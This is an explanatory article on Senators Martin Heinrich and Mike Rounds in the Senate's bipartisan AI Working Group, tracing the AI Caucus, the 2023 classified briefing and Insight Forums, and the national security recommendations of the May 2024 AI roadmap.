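# Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds in the Senate's Bipartisan AI Working Group

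## Heinrich, Rounds and the Senate AI Caucus, 2019 to mid-2023

Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, are US senators who helped lead the Senate's effort in 2023 and 2024 to develop policy on artificial intelligence (AI). They belonged to the four-member Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group (the Working Group) with Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Democratic majority leader, and Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana. During 2023 the four senators ran briefings and closed discussions with outside experts. On May 15, 2024, they published a 31-page report (the roadmap) with nonbinding AI policy recommendations for the Senate's committees.

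Heinrich and Rounds also sat on the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the CIA, the National Security Agency and the rest of the US intelligence community. They co-chaired the Senate AI Caucus, an informal group of senators interested in AI. If the roadmap includes the intelligence agencies' concerns, these two are the obvious people to have raised them. But others, including Schumer and Young, could have done so, and a seat on a committee is not evidence of how a senator used it.

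### What the Intelligence Committee's members can see

According to The Republic's *Young assigned to Senate Intelligence Committee, 3 others*, the Senate created the Intelligence Committee in 1976 to oversee intelligence activities and ensure they comply with the Constitution and the law. Each year its members review the president's intelligence budget and prepare the intelligence authorization act, which authorizes and directs the agencies. Under the committee's *Rules of Procedure of the Select Committee on Intelligence*, a majority can send a bill to the full Senate, five members can ask for an investigation, and the chairman can issue subpoenas that the committee has authorized.

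The bigger difference from other committees is access to classified material. Every member has the right to see "all papers and other material received from any source" at any time. Senators outside the committee see its classified material only when the committee or one of its members shares it. When the committee shares material, it attaches a warning about the duty to protect it, and the committee's security director records what was shared and with whom.

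Members can tell other senators what they have learned without asking permission, but only if the listener needs the information for an official purpose and the member is doing routine committee work. It is not obvious whether Working Group business would count as routine committee work. Outside those conditions, a member needs approval from the chairman and vice chairman, and a breach can go before the Senate's ethics committee. Public disclosure of classified information has a separate, stricter procedure. These rules make the influence of classified briefings hard to trace, because the roadmap could not have cited anything in them that changed Heinrich's or Rounds's mind about AI.

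Members also do not see everything. The White House controls classification, and according to the Belfer Center's *Congressional Oversight*, many presidents have held that they need to notify only the "Gang of Eight" of some activities. The eight are the party leaders in both chambers and the two most senior members of each chamber's intelligence committee. In 2023 they included Schumer but not Heinrich or Rounds.

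Senators join a caucus because a subject interests them. Unlike a committee, a caucus cannot approve a bill or demand a document. The Working Group was even less formal. It existed because Schumer "convened" it as majority leader, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks on the Release of the Roadmap*. A committee would have to write any legislation the group wanted.

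### The two senators' posts

*The Senate of the United States Committee and Subcommittee Assignments* (Merlino, 2023), the official list for the 118th Congress (2023–2024), lists seventeen senators on the Intelligence Committee. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, is chairman, and Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican, is vice chairman. Heinrich is listed fourth among the Democrats and Rounds last among the Republicans.

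Heinrich also sat on Appropriations, which decides federal spending, and on Energy and Natural Resources, and he chaired the Joint Economic Committee. He was not on the Appropriations subcommittee for defense. Rounds's assignments were more military. He sat on Armed Services and its subcommittees for cybersecurity, personnel and strategic forces. He had been the top Republican on the cybersecurity subcommittee since its creation in 2017, according to the Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds to Chair Armed Services Cybersecurity Subcommittee in 119th Congress*. He also sat on Banking, Veterans' Affairs and Indian Affairs.

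Heinrich had more experience than Rounds on the Intelligence Committee. He joined in 2013 as a freshman senator. He had wanted Armed Services, but Majority Leader Harry Reid gave him Intelligence instead, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Intel post boosts Heinrich's profile*. The date is consistent with the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich's *Heinrich Appointed To Appropriations Committee*, which counts the Congress that began in 2021 as his fifth on the committee. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *118th Congressional Committees* (2023), published that February, marked Rounds as new to the committee, so he had been there only a few months when the Working Group first met.

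Heinrich joined the Intelligence Committee in the year the NSA's surveillance programs were revealed, and he became one of the agency's critics. With two other Democrats, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, he pressed the White House to stop collecting the phone records of innocent Americans. He also proposed an amendment to stop the NSA from collecting Americans' cellphone locations in bulk, but it failed. He told the Albuquerque Journal that a secret agency inside a democracy is "a bit of a conundrum". Members of the committee oversee the intelligence agencies, so they may bring worries about the agencies to a discussion of AI as much as the agencies' own concerns.

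Schumer also had a seat on the Intelligence Committee, ex officio, because of his leadership post. Senate Resolution 30, which set the Democrats' committee memberships on February 2, 2023, lists him that way; the text is in the Congressional Record, on the page that begins with *Senate Resolution 26* (2023). The Washington Times' *Senate Intelligence Committee* describes the seat as non-voting. So three of the Working Group's four members had some formal tie to the committee from the start, and the fourth, Young, joined it in 2025.

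### The AI Caucus and its early laws

Heinrich founded the AI Caucus in 2019 with Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican. The first to join them were the Democrats Brian Schatz and Gary Peters and the Republicans Cory Gardner and Joni Ernst. MeriTalk reported at the launch that one of the caucus's main goals was to connect members of Congress and their staff with AI experts in companies, universities and the executive branch. In their launch statements, Heinrich said he wanted universities, industry, federal agencies and the national laboratories all to be able to use the technology, and Portman called AI "a mix of promise and pitfall". The parts of the statements that MeriTalk quoted did not mention defense or intelligence.

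Portman retired at the end of the 117th Congress, in January 2023, and Rounds, already a member, took over as co-chair. Rounds therefore gained his Intelligence Committee seat and his caucus post at about the same time. By September 2023 the caucus had 14 senators, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. The overlap with the Intelligence Committee was very thin. The membership list on the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich's *Artificial Intelligence Caucus* page has only two names in common with the committee's 2023 membership, and they are Heinrich and Rounds. (The page is more recent than 2023 and includes a senator who arrived in 2025, so it is not an exact snapshot.)

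Heinrich's office credits the caucus with 15 bills that became law. A caucus cannot pass anything, so the figure counts bills that its members promoted, and the early ones reached the statute book as parts of much larger laws. The office singles out these:

- **The AI Initiative Act**, together with a bill that set up a task force on shared research resources, helped launch the National AI Initiative, which coordinates and expands AI research and development across the government.
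- **The AI in Government Act** set rules for the government's own use of AI, meant to keep that use safe and trustworthy. It also created a center at the General Services Administration, which handles property and purchasing for federal agencies, to help them adopt AI systems.
- **The Deepfake Report Act** required the Department of Homeland Security to assess every year the threat from deepfakes, meaning convincing fake images, audio or video, whether foreign or domestic groups make them. The focus was on threats to national security.
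- **The AI for the Armed Forces Act** wrote into law recommendations on AI training for the military.

The last two had a clear security purpose. The first two were civilian measures, although Congress passed one of them, the AI Initiative Act, inside the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2021. The NDAA, the annual defense policy law, is one of the few bills that Congress passes every year, and lawmakers routinely attach other business to it. Three of the four acts passed that way, while the AI in Government Act was included in a year-end spending law. As Heinrich's office describes them, none of the four was aimed at the intelligence agencies. That description comes from the sponsor and leaves out most of the 15, but it suggests that the caucus had not been a channel for intelligence business before 2023.

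The training recommendations came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary advisory body that Congress created in 2018 to study what AI meant for national security and defense. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chairman. The commission issued proposals as it worked, and some became law in January 2021, two months before its final report. That report went well beyond weapons and spying, covering research funding, education and competition with China. It treated much of AI policy as a matter of national security, and because it was public and unclassified, senators outside the Intelligence Committee could read it before the Working Group formed.

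### The Working Group forms, May 2023

Schumer had begun on his own. In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Artificial Intelligence*, he said that he and his staff had met close to 100 chief executives, academics and others by early May 2023. He was also circulating an outline for regulating AI, under which independent experts would test systems before release and users would see the results. The outline had four "guardrails", which he called "who, where, how and protect". According to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Schumer meets with bipartisan group of senators to build a coalition* (2023), the first three were about transparency, to give the government the information it would need to regulate, and the fourth was about aligning AI systems with American values.

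On May 16 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked a Senate panel to regulate AI. The four senators met in Schumer's office the next day. Bloomberg Government reported that Heinrich, Rounds and Young had already signed up before Altman testified. The four then met almost weekly.

Schumer said he was modeling the AI effort on the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which he had negotiated with Young and which subsidized American semiconductor manufacturing. That law had involved many committees and had support from both parties, and he expected AI legislation to be similar. He also had a practical reason to include Republicans, since most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. Using the semiconductor law as a model also brought a security argument into the AI effort, because fear of falling behind China had driven that law.

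The recorded explanations for choosing these senators mostly describe what each one offered. Young had partnered with Schumer on CHIPS. Heinrich was an engineer and had founded the caucus. Bloomberg Government said Rounds brought national security expertise, and he told The Hill (2023) that his interest in AI came from Armed Services work on detecting cyberattacks. He also had a personal reason, because his wife Jean, who died in 2021, had received cancer treatment that used AI. He credited new treatments with giving her about five more months. Neither profile cites an Intelligence Committee seat as a reason for choosing any of the senators.

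The Intelligence Committee's leaders, Warner and Rubio, were not in the group. Bloomberg Government's long profile does not mention them, and neither of the reports from the week of the first meeting explains their absence. The official committee list suggests they were left out because they led a committee, not because Schumer wanted to keep the intelligence agencies' overseers from the center of the project. Nobody in the group was the chairman or top Republican of a full committee with the power to write bills (Heinrich's Joint Economic Committee has no such power), so the leaders of Commerce, Judiciary and Armed Services were missing as well. Schumer expected every committee to contribute on its own subject, and including a few chairmen would have annoyed the rest.

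Rounds told Axios that the group was "not taking ownership of the concept" (*Bipartisan Senate group looks to tackle AI legislation*, 2023). A member of the Armed Services Committee, he raised the idea of one wide-ranging bill similar to the defense authorization act. Don Beyer, a House Democrat with an AI bill of his own, doubted this would happen and expected separate bills on issues such as bias and privacy. Heinrich talked less about the form of the law and said the group first had to "raise the level of understanding" across the whole Senate.

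The members were concerned about security from the start, and not only the two who sat on the Intelligence Committee. Rounds told Bloomberg Government that the goal was to keep AI development in the United States and make it harder for rival powers. Young, a former Marine intelligence officer, said that one of the scariest things he had learned was how AI might help someone build a biological weapon.

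In June 2023 Schumer launched the SAFE Innovation Framework with the support of the other three senators, according to *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* (Fechner, Shapanka and Klein, 2024). SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations (meaning democratic values) and explainability, all of which had to serve the aim of innovation. The security heading covered both national security and the economic security of workers who might lose their jobs to AI. The spring guardrails had no such heading, at least as New Hampshire Public Radio described them. The only evidence that Rounds and Heinrich prompted the change is its timing, and Schumer already had the China argument from the CHIPS negotiations. The framework set out aims but had no bill attached. To develop it, the four senators first set out to teach their colleagues about AI in three closed briefings that summer, one of them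 classified.

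## The classified briefing and the Insight Forums, July to December 2023

The classified briefing took place on the afternoon of July 11, 2023, in the Capitol's secure facility, and was open to every senator. The speakers were Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence; Vice Admiral Trey Whitworth, the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images and maps; Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense; and Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser. In a letter reported in The Hill's *Senators to receive first ever classified briefing on artificial intelligence* (2023), Schumer told colleagues they would learn "how we're using and investing in AI to protect our national security" and what adversaries were doing.

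The briefing let the intelligence agencies reach the Working Group without going through Heinrich or Rounds. Haines and Whitworth spoke directly to Schumer, Young and dozens of other senators. Rounds counted 59 senators, while Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A 'Candid, Wake Up Call,' Schumer Says* put the number at about 70. It is hard to judge how much the senators learned. Markwayne Mullin, an Oklahoma Republican, called it an introduction "at a 30,000-foot level", but Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, said he now had a more "granular understanding" of American and Chinese capabilities.

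The classified briefing was the second of three summer briefings, although the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's roadmap describes the series as "culminating in the first ever all-senators classified briefing". On the morning of the classified briefing, Schumer called it "our second all-Senate briefing" in remarks printed in the Congressional Record (2023). Later that week, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing The Third All-Senate Briefing*, he set the last one for July 26. José-Marie Griffiths, who had served on the NSCAI, moderated that final briefing, on the future of AI. The roadmap's mistake probably comes from Schumer's original plan, announced in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing Historic and Vital All Senators Briefings*, which put the classified session last.

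After the classified briefing, Heinrich said of chatbots in The Hill's *Senators grapple with response to AI after first classified briefing*, "These models are not built to tell you the truth." He explained that they predict what sounds like a good response, often with no guardrails. He also thought senators should act while the issue did not yet feel "particularly partisan".

Rounds told Fox News (2023) that the panel had explained what the United States was using and which of its adversaries' capabilities should concern it. He said of members without a background in the subject, "I think it woke them up" to how deeply AI was already part of American defenses. He himself had no new concerns about US competitiveness.

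Rubio, the Intelligence Committee's vice chairman, doubted that regulation would achieve much, because other countries would develop whatever the United States prohibited. He saw "some role" for rules on the government's own use of AI in defense, but said that beyond that he did not know enough "to even understand what it is we're trying to regulate". These remarks do not suggest that the committee's members had a shared position to bring to the Working Group.

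### How the forums worked

The nine Insight Forums ran from September 13 to December 6, 2023. The first was a general session with 22 guests, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. The next six dealt with innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses (such as finance and health care), elections, privacy and liability, and transparency and copyright. The last two, held on the same day, were about AI risks and national security. According to the Working Group, more than 150 experts took part. The attendance figures in Tech Policy Press's *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) add up to 165, which counts two people twice.

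Schumer wanted an alternative to committee hearings, where senators take turns asking questions for five minutes each. At the forums, the guests talked to one another while the four senators moderated. *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023) reported that each guest at the first forum had three minutes to speak, and then Schumer and Rounds led a group discussion. Other senators could listen but could not ask questions. Reporters saw only the start. The senators published the guests' written statements, but the public learned about the discussions mainly from participants who spoke to the press.

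Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, attended the first forum and called closed sessions for tech giants a "terrible precedent". She objected that the senators were silent and the public was absent. *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (Washington Examiner, 2023) quotes her as saying that at a hearing, "senators get to ask them tough questions". Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit, estimated the guests' combined wealth at $550 billion and doubted that they could represent the broader public.

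Rounds answered that some guests might be "a little bit more candid" behind closed doors, as MeriTalk reported the day before the first forum. He also pointed out that the guests competed with one another and disagreed about regulation. Heinrich said the aim was for colleagues to get information "directly from some of these leaders". Young called the criticism "unhelpful" and asked Warren and Hawley who was missing from the list.

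Rounds may have been right about candor, but neither he nor Young answered Warren's point about questioning the executives. The complaint about the guest list got more of a response. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor who attended the fourth forum, told Miller that the first had been unbalanced and the later ones more diverse. Axios (2023) reported that Schumer had said future forums could be open to the public, but they all stayed private.

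Heinrich and Rounds brought different interests to the first forum. The day before, Heinrich had said he was asking, "what's the threshold at which you begin to regulate something?" He wanted to leave low-risk uses unregulated, but to test a system that drives a car until people knew how it would behave. Rounds told the guests that AI's rapid progress had inspired calls for "a new Manhattan-like project", a reference to the program that built the first atomic bomb, according to Elkind's *Here's what GOP Sen. Mike Rounds told Musk, Zuckerberg, other experts* (2023). Afterwards, Heinrich praised "how nuanced" the conversation was and said it had not followed partisan lines, according to the U.S. Senate's *Heinrich Convenes First Bipartisan Senate AI Insight Forum*.

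More than 65 senators went to that first session. Besides the four hosts, Miller recorded only two senators at the eighth forum and five at the ninth, both held on December 6.

### The eighth forum, on AI risks

Schumer began the eighth forum by asking its 17 participants to give their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)" in thirty seconds or less. P(doom) is slang for the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, will be disastrous for humanity.

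Malo Bourgon put his estimate somewhere in the double digits. He runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and he told Miller that he did not find an exact number useful. He considered the odds "unacceptably high" whether they were those of a coin flip or of Russian roulette. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had signed an open letter that March calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He rejected the question. He thought it was a mistake to forecast the danger like the weather, because it is "a decision problem" whose outcome depends on what people choose to do.

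Others answered zero. Russell said these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. His observation is a reason to be suspicious of their answers, but it does not show they were wrong. Miller does not list who gave which answer.

Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, was also skeptical but did not give a number. She put the risk from AGI in the same range as other hypothetical, unproven risks, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. Okezue Bell, the president of Fidutam, said one of the most heated arguments was about whether AGI should be the main worry. His organization pointed to discrimination and disinformation, which it thought could "snowball" into much larger dangers.

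The first hour was about risks, with Schumer and Young asking most of the questions. Rounds and Heinrich led the second, on solutions. National security came up here too, when Schumer (2023) asked in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* whether AI could make it easier to create a deadly new pathogen, and whether other countries would hold back on AGI if the United States did. Some participants wanted more time for solutions. Russell complained that many people had said there was no risk, while nobody had claimed to know how to solve the problem.

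At the end, Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, listed four points on which he thought everyone could agree:

- AI can do great good if people manage it properly, but it carries immediate and long-term risks.
- Competition among open-source developers could improve safety, if the leading companies became more open.
- The government must create and enforce guardrails to stop unscrupulous companies from starting a race to the bottom.
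- The federal government should help advance research on alignment, meaning research on making AI systems act as people intend, because it is "key to decreasing existential risk".

The fourth point was hard to justify, because several people in the room had just put that risk at zero. Schumer himself told reporters that some participants had been less alarmed than he expected, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023).

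### The ninth forum, on national security

The ninth forum began at 3 p.m. the same day. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 participants:

| Background | Participants |
|---|---|
| Companies, investors and a trade association | Alex Karp (Palantir), Brian Schimpf (Anduril), Brandon Tseng (Shield AI), Alex Wang (Scale AI), Scott Philips (Vannevar Labs), Horacio Rozanski (Booz Allen Hamilton), Bill Chappell (Microsoft), Devaki Raj (CrowdAI), Teresa Carlson (General Catalyst), Eric Fanning (Aerospace Industries Association) |
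| Former officials, officers and a former senator | Michèle Flournoy (former undersecretary of defense), Jack Shanahan (retired Air Force lieutenant general), John Antal (retired colonel), Charles McMillan (former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory), Rob Portman (co-founder of the AI Caucus) |
| Policy research organizations | Eric Schmidt (Special Competitive Studies Project), Gregory Allen (Center for Strategic and International Studies), Anna Puglisi (Georgetown University) |
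| Civil liberties groups and a labor union | Patrick Toomey (American Civil Liberties Union), Faiza Patel (Brennan Center for Justice), Matthew Biggs (International Federation of Professional and Technical Engineers) |

Miller judged this "perhaps the least balanced" of the nine forums. No serving intelligence officials were on the list, so other people discussed the agencies' needs. The agencies' own leaders had spoken at the classified briefing in July. A few guests had ties to the senators' earlier work, Portman through the AI Caucus and Schmidt through the NSCAI, and Los Alamos is in Heinrich's state. These ties do not establish who invited them. None of the five visiting senators belonged to the Intelligence Committee. Its chairman, Warner, had attended the forum on transparency and copyright a week earlier.

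Schumer led the first part, on innovation and competition with the Chinese government, and then Rounds, Young and Heinrich each moderated a section. In his introduction, Schumer said that China was the only other country investing in AI on the American scale, and asked how "the Pentagon and our intelligence agencies" could obtain and maintain the most advanced systems (*Senator Schumer Opening Remarks*, 2023). He put his first questions to Schmidt, about developing AI for defense and intelligence. On the public evidence, it was Schumer who put the intelligence agencies on the forum's agenda. Miller's account is the fullest, but it doesn't include what Heinrich and Rounds asked in their sections.

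### Faster adoption, testing and exemptions

Two participants on the civil liberties side wrote in Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations* that the "vast majority" of the executives and former officials had called for national security agencies to adopt AI quickly. Two of the executives, Tseng and Karp, ran companies that sell to the military. *Brandon Tseng's statement for U.S. Senate Artificial Intelligence Insight Forum* (2023) called for "appropriate regulatory waivers for AI used for national security", stable funding and contracting reform. Karp told Axios that military AI should get one percent of the Pentagon's budget.

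Flournoy told Miller that nobody was proposing to adopt AI "willy nilly". She thought the question was how to expand its use quickly where the government could do so responsibly. The participants also discussed faster security clearances and new ways to recruit technical staff, such as a digital service academy. Biggs, the union president, objected when executives urged the government to "make big bets on AI". He wanted strict oversight of the billions of dollars involved and humans in every national security decision.

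Shanahan had more direct experience of getting AI into military use than most people there. He had led Project Maven, an early Pentagon AI program, and then the department's Joint AI Center. Shanahan (2023), in *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)*, agreed with the companies that the Pentagon should spend much more and accept more risk. But he also explained that AI projects often stay small because the military adds AI to old weapons and software as a "sidecar", when it should include AI in the requirements early in a system's development. The military also needs better data management and computing infrastructure, which a larger AI budget would not automatically provide.

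To avoid the danger of moving too fast, he proposed starting with basic versions and improving them through exercises and constant contact between developers, testers and users. He thought testing might matter even more for AI than for other military equipment at this stage, and saw "no inherent contradiction" between testing and speed. He also wanted the intelligence agencies to keep up-to-date comparisons of American, Chinese and Russian AI, including how the rival militaries were organizing to use it. He warned that exaggerated ideas of each other's progress could push both sides to deploy unsafe systems. He therefore recommended talks with China, and rejected the claim that the United States had already lost the AI race.

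Toomey and Patel started with the people on whom the agencies use AI. Toomey (2023), in *Statement of Patrick Toomey*, criticized a "two-tiered approach" that set strong safeguards for most of the government but broadly exempted intelligence and defense. Patel (2023), in *Statement of Faiza Patel*, traced these exemptions through three documents. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 left out the intelligence community entirely and excused the Defense Department from listing its uses of AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 kept those exclusions and added one for "national security systems", a category that covers all intelligence activities, but promised a separate memorandum on them. Draft guidance from the White House budget office contained similar exemptions. The exempt systems would not have to meet minimum standards for accuracy and fairness or appear in the public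 lists of AI uses that other agencies publish.

Patel described an FBI facial recognition system that can return up to 50 possible matches for a photograph. According to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the FBI did not test how often the system matched the wrong person. The bureau reasoned that the results were only leads, so there could be no false positives. Toomey wrote that the NSA may use AI to help choose surveillance targets and to process intercepted calls, and he asked for the release of an inspector general's review that began in 2021. The evidence was strongest for the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, where audits and released documents exist. Toomey had to write mostly about what the NSA might be doing, and the lack of public information was part of his complaint.

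The better testing Shanahan recommended could reduce false matches, but it would meet only some of these objections. Toomey argued that even perfectly accurate facial recognition would make a vast surveillance network possible. Patel wanted an independent body to oversee AI's effects on privacy and civil liberties. Toomey asked Congress to urge the president to extend the existing safeguards, with exceptions only for specific national security needs, and to legislate if necessary. These limits on exemptions conflicted directly with the position of Tseng, who wanted Congress to provide waivers for national security AI.

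Toomey also cited the NSCAI's final report, saying the government had ignored its recommendation to assess AI's risks to privacy, free expression and equal protection. Schmidt, who had chaired the commission, called for more funding at the same meeting. Support for the NSCAI's work could therefore mean different things, depending on which recommendations a senator took from it. Heinrich had criticized NSA surveillance in the past, so he had reason to side with Toomey, but Miller's report does not record his response.

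In *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*, Schumer (2023) listed three points of consensus from the forum: that American leadership in AI could strengthen national security, that keeping this lead required "robust investments" in the defense AI industry, and that no effort in this area could ignore competition with China. The first and third points repeat his opening remarks almost word for word, so they are poor evidence of what the discussion added. The second matches what the companies asked for. The list omits the exemptions and independent oversight, which were central to Toomey and Patel's statements.

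Rounds told reporters that the group had "five or six" bills in mind but would not name them. If the four senators claimed "pride of ownership" now, he said, committees would be less willing to work on the ideas. He preferred to hand the ideas over, and said that "afterwards we can grin and say we had a part in that". Congress was about to release the text of that year's defense authorization act, which Axios expected to include some AI provisions. Rounds said those provisions would not be enough and that Congress would have to make AI part of the focus "every single year".

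## National security in the May 2024 roadmap

The four senators in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published their roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, on May 15, 2024. It lists policies in eight areas where they saw enough agreement for both parties to consider them, and encourages Senate committees to take them up. National security is the last area and takes up less than three pages. MeriTalk counted 13 recommendations there, some of which have little to do with spying or war, such as using AI to manage space debris. The innovation chapter has a separate list of defense spending priorities.

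### Recommendations for the intelligence agencies

Only three recommendations mention the intelligence agencies or their director. In one, the senators encouraged the Defense Department and the intelligence community to develop career paths and training for digital engineers, especially in AI. They cited Section 230 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 as the outline, so they were extending an existing policy. In a related recommendation that applies to the whole executive branch, the senators urged committees to keep checking that the government handles security clearance applications efficiently, with "swift processing for AI talent". Engineers can't work on classified systems without a clearance, and those who have to wait for one may take private jobs instead.

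The senators also wanted the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the Defense Department and the Energy Department to work with commercial AI developers to stop large language models and other advanced models from "inadvertently leaking or reconstructing sensitive or classified information". A model can leak a secret only if the secret was in its training data or in material that someone gave it, but it could reconstruct a secret it never had access to by combining public facts into a conclusion that the government has classified. Keeping classified documents out of the training data therefore doesn't prevent reconstruction. Developers also can't easily test for reconstruction because they don't know what the secrets are, which is a good reason to involve the agencies.

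In the last of the three, the senators acknowledged "the ongoing work" of the intelligence community to monitor AI developed by adversaries, including AGI. They encouraged committees to consider legislation to strengthen this monitoring and sustain it over the long term. They gave no findings and named no country in this passage, but they publicly confirmed that the agencies were already watching for AGI abroad.

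### Export controls and chips

Export controls restrict what companies can sell or send to other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs them for semiconductors and other sensitive technologies. The senators wanted committees to find out whether the bureau needed new powers to deal with AI. They also asked for a framework for deciding "when, or if," to put export controls on powerful AI systems themselves.

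AI models are harder to control than chips because a trained model is a set of files that can be sent abroad over the internet, while chips have to be shipped. Some developers also publish their models for anyone to download, so any export rule for models would have to deal with open release. The senators raised open release only in their chapter on AI risks, where they asked committees to study the differences between closed and open-source models.

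They also asked committees to examine the feasibility of "on-chip security mechanisms" for high-end AI chips, without describing any. Such proposals usually involve features that check a chip's location or stop it from working without authorization. These features could keep working after a chip has left the country, when inspectors can no longer see who is using it. For routine export control work, the senators wanted emergency funding for the bureau to buy modern data analysis software and have enough staff to check compliance.

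### The Restricted Data comparison

In the most far-reaching proposal, the senators asked committees to develop a test for when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should treat it as classified. They cited the Energy Department's treatment of Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear secrets, as a possible model.

The department's rules are in *Title 10* of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Restricted Data means all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

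Congress created the Restricted Data category in the Atomic Energy Act. Ordinary national security secrets are classified under an executive order, which a later president can change, and an official has to decide to classify them. New information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is instead treated as classified until the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification makes a decision. It also never becomes public automatically after a set time, although ordinary secrets can.

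The rules apply to anyone who generates information that might be Restricted Data, including companies and private institutions, whereas ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. People who misclassify information, even through negligence, can face penalties ranging from a reprimand to criminal punishment. The Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence can jointly remove information about foreign nuclear programs from the Restricted Data category when intelligence work requires it, and then protect it much like ordinary classified information.

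If Congress applied all of this to AI, a company could finish training a model with its own money and find that the model was already a government secret. The comparison is imperfect because Restricted Data covers a particular subject matter, and an engineer usually knows when a document is about bomb design. The senators' test depends on how much harm an adversary could do with a system, which its developer may learn only by testing it. A general-purpose model may also be the company's main product, and it could have very few customers if it were classified.

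The senators did not say how much of the nuclear system they wanted to copy. They asked for a framework "using approaches such as" Restricted Data, which could mean only strict handling rules for a few systems. The idea still alarmed Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. In *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, a collection of responses by Miller and Hendrix (2024), he welcomed the proposals on training and skills but described new export controls and a nuclear-style secrecy regime as answers to "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks".

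Melissa Hopkins, a health security adviser at Johns Hopkins University, disagreed about export controls. She told Frazier (*The Road to Regulating AI*, 2024) that she was "really encouraged" to see them included.

### AGI, autonomous weapons and biological threats

The senators used the term AGI only in the national security chapter, although participants in the forum on AI risks had argued about it at length. They noted that experts did not agree on what AGI is or how anyone would know it had arrived. They wanted committees to define it better with expert help, then estimate how likely it is and how much harm it could do, and base a policy on the results. This order is sensible if the experts can agree, but committees could spend years on the definition if they can't.

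The senators praised the Defense Department for being open about its policy on fully autonomous lethal weapons. They encouraged committees to consider writing parts of that policy into law, or requiring notifications when the department develops or deploys such weapons. The department can change its own policy, so a law would give Congress more control.

The roadmap states that AI could increase the risk from bioweapons. It refers committees to the recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, including those on how to keep adversaries from acquiring what they would need for an AI-enhanced weapons program. Its defense spending list includes funding for several departments to assess and reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI makes worse. The list also supports the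 use of AI in chemical and biological synthesis, with safeguards against dangerous materials and pathogens.

### The money

The senators' largest request was for civilian research. They wanted the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defense AI innovation, the level the NSCAI had proposed in 2021, and to reach that level "as soon as possible." The commission had recommended doubling this spending each year, to $8 billion in fiscal year 2024, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion from 2026 on. To catch up, the senators asked the Appropriations Committee to prepare an emergency spending bill.

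News coverage sometimes understated the request. Jalonick (2024), in *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI*, reported it as at least $32 billion over three years, but the commission's figures for 2024 to 2026 add up to $56 billion. The schedule was also out of date, because fiscal year 2024 was more than half over when the roadmap appeared. According to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*, the government invested roughly $3.3 billion in non-defense AI research and development in fiscal year 2025, about a fifth of what the commission had wanted for that year.

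The senators supported defense funding "commensurate with the requirements needed to address national security threats, risks, and opportunities", but did not specify an amount. They listed 12 priorities, including testbeds and model evaluation tools for the National Nuclear Security Administration, more money for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and in-house supercomputers. Another priority was to make it easier for military programs to share sensor data, including data from highly secret "special access" programs.

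The senators left out the NSCAI's defense figure. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the commission wanted the Pentagon's annual budget for AI research and development to reach $8 billion by 2025. None of the 12 priorities mentions the intelligence agencies, but the senators may still have wanted money for them, since those agencies' budgets are largely secret.

### How intelligence concerns reached the text

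For most of the security recommendations, the public record does not point to Heinrich or Rounds.

The bioweapons item has the clearest history, which traces to Todd Young, a member of the biotechnology commission that the item cites. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (2024) welcomed the roadmap five days after its release. Its chair, Jason Kelly, said the commission had been collaborating with the Working Group, "grounded by Senator Todd Young's leadership". Young did not sit on the Intelligence Committee at the time.

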